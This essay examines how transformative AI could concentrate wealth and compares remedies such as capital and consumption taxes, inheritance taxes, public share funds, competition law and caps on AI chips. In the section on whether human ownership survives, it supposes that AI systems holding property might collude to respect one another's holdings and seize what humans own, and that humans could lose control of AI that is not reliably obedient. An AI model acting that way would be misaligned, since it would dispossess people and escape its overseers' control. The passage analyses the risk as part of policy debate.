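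Taxes within the United States would not help people elsewhere. Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines that make their workers more productive, but this stops helping once machines can run without workers. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) note in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that a country whose AI and machines belong to foreigners might even look more equal, because the income goes abroad and everyone at home is poorer.

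### Would human ownership survive?

Trammell and Patel imagine that the heirs of today's rich will own nearly everything. Zvi collects objections from people who think human ownership might not last. If AI systems run the factories, the armies and the courts, a person's legal claim has value only if those systems enforce it. Yudkowsky compares such a claim to an index card that reads "I OWN YOU" in crayon, held up to the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, points out that property rights have not reliably survived changes of this size in the past. Kulveit sees faith in AI shares as a second stage of denial, which people reach after giving up the belief that their labour will always be valuable.

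The owners could lose out even if nobody broke the law. Beren points to the landed aristocracy, which held most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost its dominance within one or two centuries, often peacefully. Factories earned more than farmland, and the people who built them often started with small loans and reinvested their profits. Aristocrats would have needed to buy into those firms early, which is hard even now because index funds don't hold young private companies. Landowners also didn't know how much a factory owner could afford to pay for a site, so they couldn't charge enough rent to capture the whole gain.

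Beren expects AI systems to take the role of the industrialists. If the original owners lose 1% of their share in each round of investment, they lose half of it after about 70 rounds. Beren thinks incumbents probably keep less than half of new value today. If they lost half their share each round, it would fall to about 0.1% of its original size in ten rounds. They may lose control even sooner, because a company's managers know far more about it than its shareholders do, and AI managers would know even more.

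Letting AI systems own property would speed this up. Guive Assadi has proposed it as a way to give them a stake in the legal system. Zvi thinks AI-run businesses would struggle to operate without property rights, but that AI systems with those rights would end up holding nearly all the capital. They might then agree to respect one another's property and take what humans had left, as rulers have often done to groups that were rich but powerless.

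Growiec and colleagues describe a gentler version, in which AI systems respect human property and build up their own capital alongside it. Suppose people start with 99% of all capital and their capital grows at 3% a year, while capital under AI control grows at 30%. People own about 23% after 25 years and less than 0.1% after 50, although their wealth has by then more than quadrupled. The AI systems have taken the place of the one rich household, and billionaires are among those whose share shrinks. The human and AI economies might also come into conflict over land, energy and minerals.

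If these writers are right, rule by human capitalists would be unstable. People would either keep democratic control and eventually redistribute extreme fortunes, or lose control, in which case the capitalists would lose their fortunes too.

#### The best reply

The industrialists who displaced the aristocracy were people, who could sign contracts and keep their profits. An AI system can't legally do either unless lawmakers allow it, so the profits of an AI-run factory would go to its shareholders. Astral Codex Ten observes that companies and governments want AI that obeys them, and Beren agrees that there is little direct economic reason to build AI systems with independent aims. Obedient machines could protect owners' property more reliably than any human police force, because they would never side with a crowd.

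This reply works only if developers can make very capable AI reliably obedient. If they can't, holding shares won't protect the owners. Anyone who thinks permanent human oligarchy is the main danger is therefore assuming that developers will succeed.

Having obedient machines also doesn't guarantee that shareholders stay in charge, because power would belong to whoever gives the machines orders. That might be a government or a handful of executives, and a passive investor's wealth would depend on their goodwill. A small group that both owned and commanded the machines could last much longer than a large class living on dividends.

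Beren expects the transition to take decades or centuries, and thinks human political power may outlast human economic power. Even if concentrated wealth eventually disappeared, it could do harm during that period by shaping laws and AI systems.

### What each remedy would change

Owners of capital earn a return, keep what is left after tax, reinvest it and pass it on to heirs. Each remedy acts on a different step.

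| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive capital tax | How much owners keep and reinvest | Slower growth; capital may leave |
| Consumption tax | How much owners can spend on themselves | Wealth and power stay concentrated |
| Inheritance tax | How much passes to heirs | It acts once a generation |
| Public ownership of shares | Who receives the return | Somebody must pay for the shares and vote them |
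| Competition law | Extra profits of dominant firms | Ordinary returns stay with the owners |
| Collective bargaining over data | What AI firms pay for information | It works only while AI needs new human work |

#### Taxing capital or taxing spending

A progressive capital tax acts most directly on accumulation, but it would slow growth more under full automation than it does now. Suppose machines earn 20% a year and owners reinvest 80% of what they keep. The economy would grow at 16% a year without a tax, and at 8% if the government took half the return and distributed it to people who spent it all. After 25 years, the untaxed economy would be 41 times its original size and the taxed one 7 times. If most people owned nothing and couldn't earn wages, they would still be far better off with the tax.

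The economist Tom Holden, whose argument Zvi reports, would rather tax consumption than capital. He thinks inequality matters in consumption but not in wealth, and that taxing capital cuts investment when capital is the only input. Trammell and Patel have since added that a flat consumption tax, paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't distort saving in the simplest fully automated economy, because it would tax spending at the same rate every year.

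A consumption tax barely reduces large fortunes. An owner with $100 billion who earns $20 billion a year and spends $100 million would pay $50 million under a 50% consumption tax, but $10 billion under a 50% tax on capital income. Holden's position is reasonable if the only concern is how well people live. If the concern is political power, Trammell and Patel conclude that a flat tax isn't enough and that larger fortunes must be taxed at higher rates.

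Albrecht argues, also in Zvi's account, that the effect of a capital tax depends on how much people cut their saving in response. The tax may add little to the return that AI hardware must earn. For example, if a machine loses 30% of its value each year and investors require 3% for waiting, it must earn 33% of its price each year. A 50% tax on the return after depreciation raises that only to 36%. But if extra machines hardly lower the return, as in a fully automated economy, even a small rise in the required return could stop a lot of investment.

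Growiec and colleagues find that a consumption tax would reduce income inequality less than a tax aimed at computing power and robots. They also cite the economists Korinek and Lockwood, who warn that a consumption tax could fail once AI systems use much of the output for purposes other than human consumption. Zvi objects that it would tax people but not AI systems. These are good reasons to see a consumption tax as a tax for the transition, when wages are shrinking but people still do most of the spending.

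A tax on AI use, such as a charge per token, looks even less durable. In Growiec and colleagues' framework, AI software becomes abundant while chips and robots become the scarce input, so income shifts from software to hardware and the tax raises less and less. Land can't move abroad or shrink in response to a tax, but taxes on natural resources can raise at most what those resources earn, now about 5% of income.

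#### Taxing inheritances

People seem to care less about money they leave to heirs than about money they will spend themselves, and roughly half of what they leave is savings they didn't live long enough to spend. An inheritance tax should therefore reduce saving by less than a yearly tax would, and the government could use the revenue to give every child a starting sum.

An inheritance tax applies only about once a generation. If one fortune grows nine percentage points a year faster than another, the ratio between them rises about 15-fold over a 30-year generation. Undoing that would take a tax of about 93% on the faster-growing fortune. Zvi expects very rich people with advanced medicine not to die, which would leave no inheritances to tax.

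#### Owning shares in common

Public ownership gives everyone part of the return on capital directly. Growiec and colleagues favour this approach, which they call universal basic capital, along with cash payments financed by capital taxes. Unlike the cash payments, universal basic capital changes who owns the machines as well as who receives the income. People must not be able to sell their shares, or many would do so and ownership would concentrate again.

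Shares also keep up with growth automatically. If average income is $80,000, a basic income of $20,000 is a quarter of it. After 25 years of 15% annual growth, the same payment is less than 1% of average income. Governments could link the payment to capital income, but owners would have a reason to lobby against the link every year.

Dynan and colleagues note that a tax on profits already resembles part-ownership, but they see advantages in the government owning shares. A narrow majority can cut a tax more easily than it can give away shares, companies are better at avoiding taxes than at avoiding payments to their own shareholders, and people may feel that a dividend is theirs by right. One difficulty is how to acquire the shares. If the government borrows to buy them, taxpayers bear the risk that the stock market falls. It could instead require companies to hand over shares, and one proposal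 sets each company's contribution by its domestic sales, since a company can move its factories more easily than its customers.

Someone must also decide how a public fund votes its shares. Officials who control the country's largest companies could favour friends or punish critics, but if the fund never votes, the executives stay in charge. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes, so a public fund could spread the company's profits but not the power to direct its AI.

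Private promises to share the gains haven't been reliable. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns at 100 times their money, with the rest going to a nonprofit. At the end of 2024, it announced that it planned to change this structure.

#### Competition and bargaining over data

Competition law can reduce extra profits, but it can't spread ownership, as in the example of the family that owns a thousand competing grain farms. It might also speed up job losses. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an AI monopolist that keeps its price high, so fewer firms adopt AI. Workers whom AI can replace, such as translators, lose less than they would under competition, but there is also less extra output to share.

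Taxing the monopolist's profits can't compensate those workers at first, because their losses grow faster than the profits. The profits become large enough later, as AI improves. The monopolist is the only owner of capital in the model, so the model is of little use for predicting who would gain from a competitive industry that needed huge data centres.

Vincent and colleagues want the people who produce information to bargain as groups. Journalists, researchers and artists would pool the rights to their work in organisations they trust, which would block unauthorised AI training and negotiate payment and conditions of use. A whole profession refusing permission might change AI companies' behaviour, which a single writer cannot do. Because regulators could treat these organisations as cartels under competition law, Vincent and colleagues ask regulators to explicitly permit such groups, although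 they admit that workers' organisations could become harmful cartels too.

They doubt that regulation alone would work, because AI companies have political influence. They also doubt that free models would work, because using them profitably takes capital. Bargaining avoids both problems as long as AI companies still need new human work. But it would pay the people whose data are valuable and leave out most others, and their bargaining power would fade if AI systems learned mainly from their own experience.

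#### Limiting the machines

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested that countries cap the production of robots and AI chips, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens. Growiec and colleagues treat this as a capital tax combined with a basic income, and one that is harder to evade because companies pay before they build. The cap would slow capital accumulation, and it would also slow AI self-improvement by limiting the computing power available for research. However, it would reduce economic growth and require extensive monitoring, and a country that stayed outside the agreement could gain a large advantage.

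### Acting early or waiting

Dynan and colleagues consider waiting to see what AI does before changing much, which avoids spending heavily on problems that never occur. A basic income of $15,000 a year for every American would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. Cash may also not be what people want most. In a survey of 12,000 Americans they cite, 67% thought a future without traditional jobs would be mostly bad, and more preferred a guaranteed job to a universal payment.

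If workers' political influence shrinks with their share of income, however, the best time to pass a law limiting concentration is before anyone urgently needs it. A reasonable compromise is to set up a small scheme early. For instance, a public fund could begin with a few per cent of shares, and an automatic rule could raise its holdings if capital's share of income passed a fixed level. Owners could still lobby to repeal the rule, but they would have to take something away from every citizen.

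### When concentration becomes a catastrophe

Concentrated wealth is an injustice that people can reverse as long as those who lose from it can still change the rules. Very high concentration has reversed before, as it did in the United States after 1939. How much the richest own matters less than who controls the government and its means of force. If elections still worked and the army obeyed the winner, a country could tax a family that owned 98% of everything within a year. It might never be able to tax ten people who owned half the wealth if they also commanded the only robot army.

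Concentration becomes a catastrophe when it can no longer be reversed, or when people die before it is. People with neither wages nor property would depend on tax-funded aid or charity for food, and later reform can't help those who have starved. Humans could also lose control permanently if competition for market share rewarded the least careful developers, as Vincent and colleagues expect.

A permanently unequal society could still be comfortable. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, describes a best case that resembles a richer, more static and less equal Norway, where everybody lives well but nobody born without capital can affect the wider world. Zvi would accept that if politics stayed stable. Others would call it a catastrophe because nobody could ever choose differently.

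By this standard, California's vote was a setback for opponents of concentration but far from a catastrophe. Proposition 42 makes future wealth taxes harder to pass, but the health workers' union SEIU-UHW already plans to try again in 2028, when the same electorate will decide.
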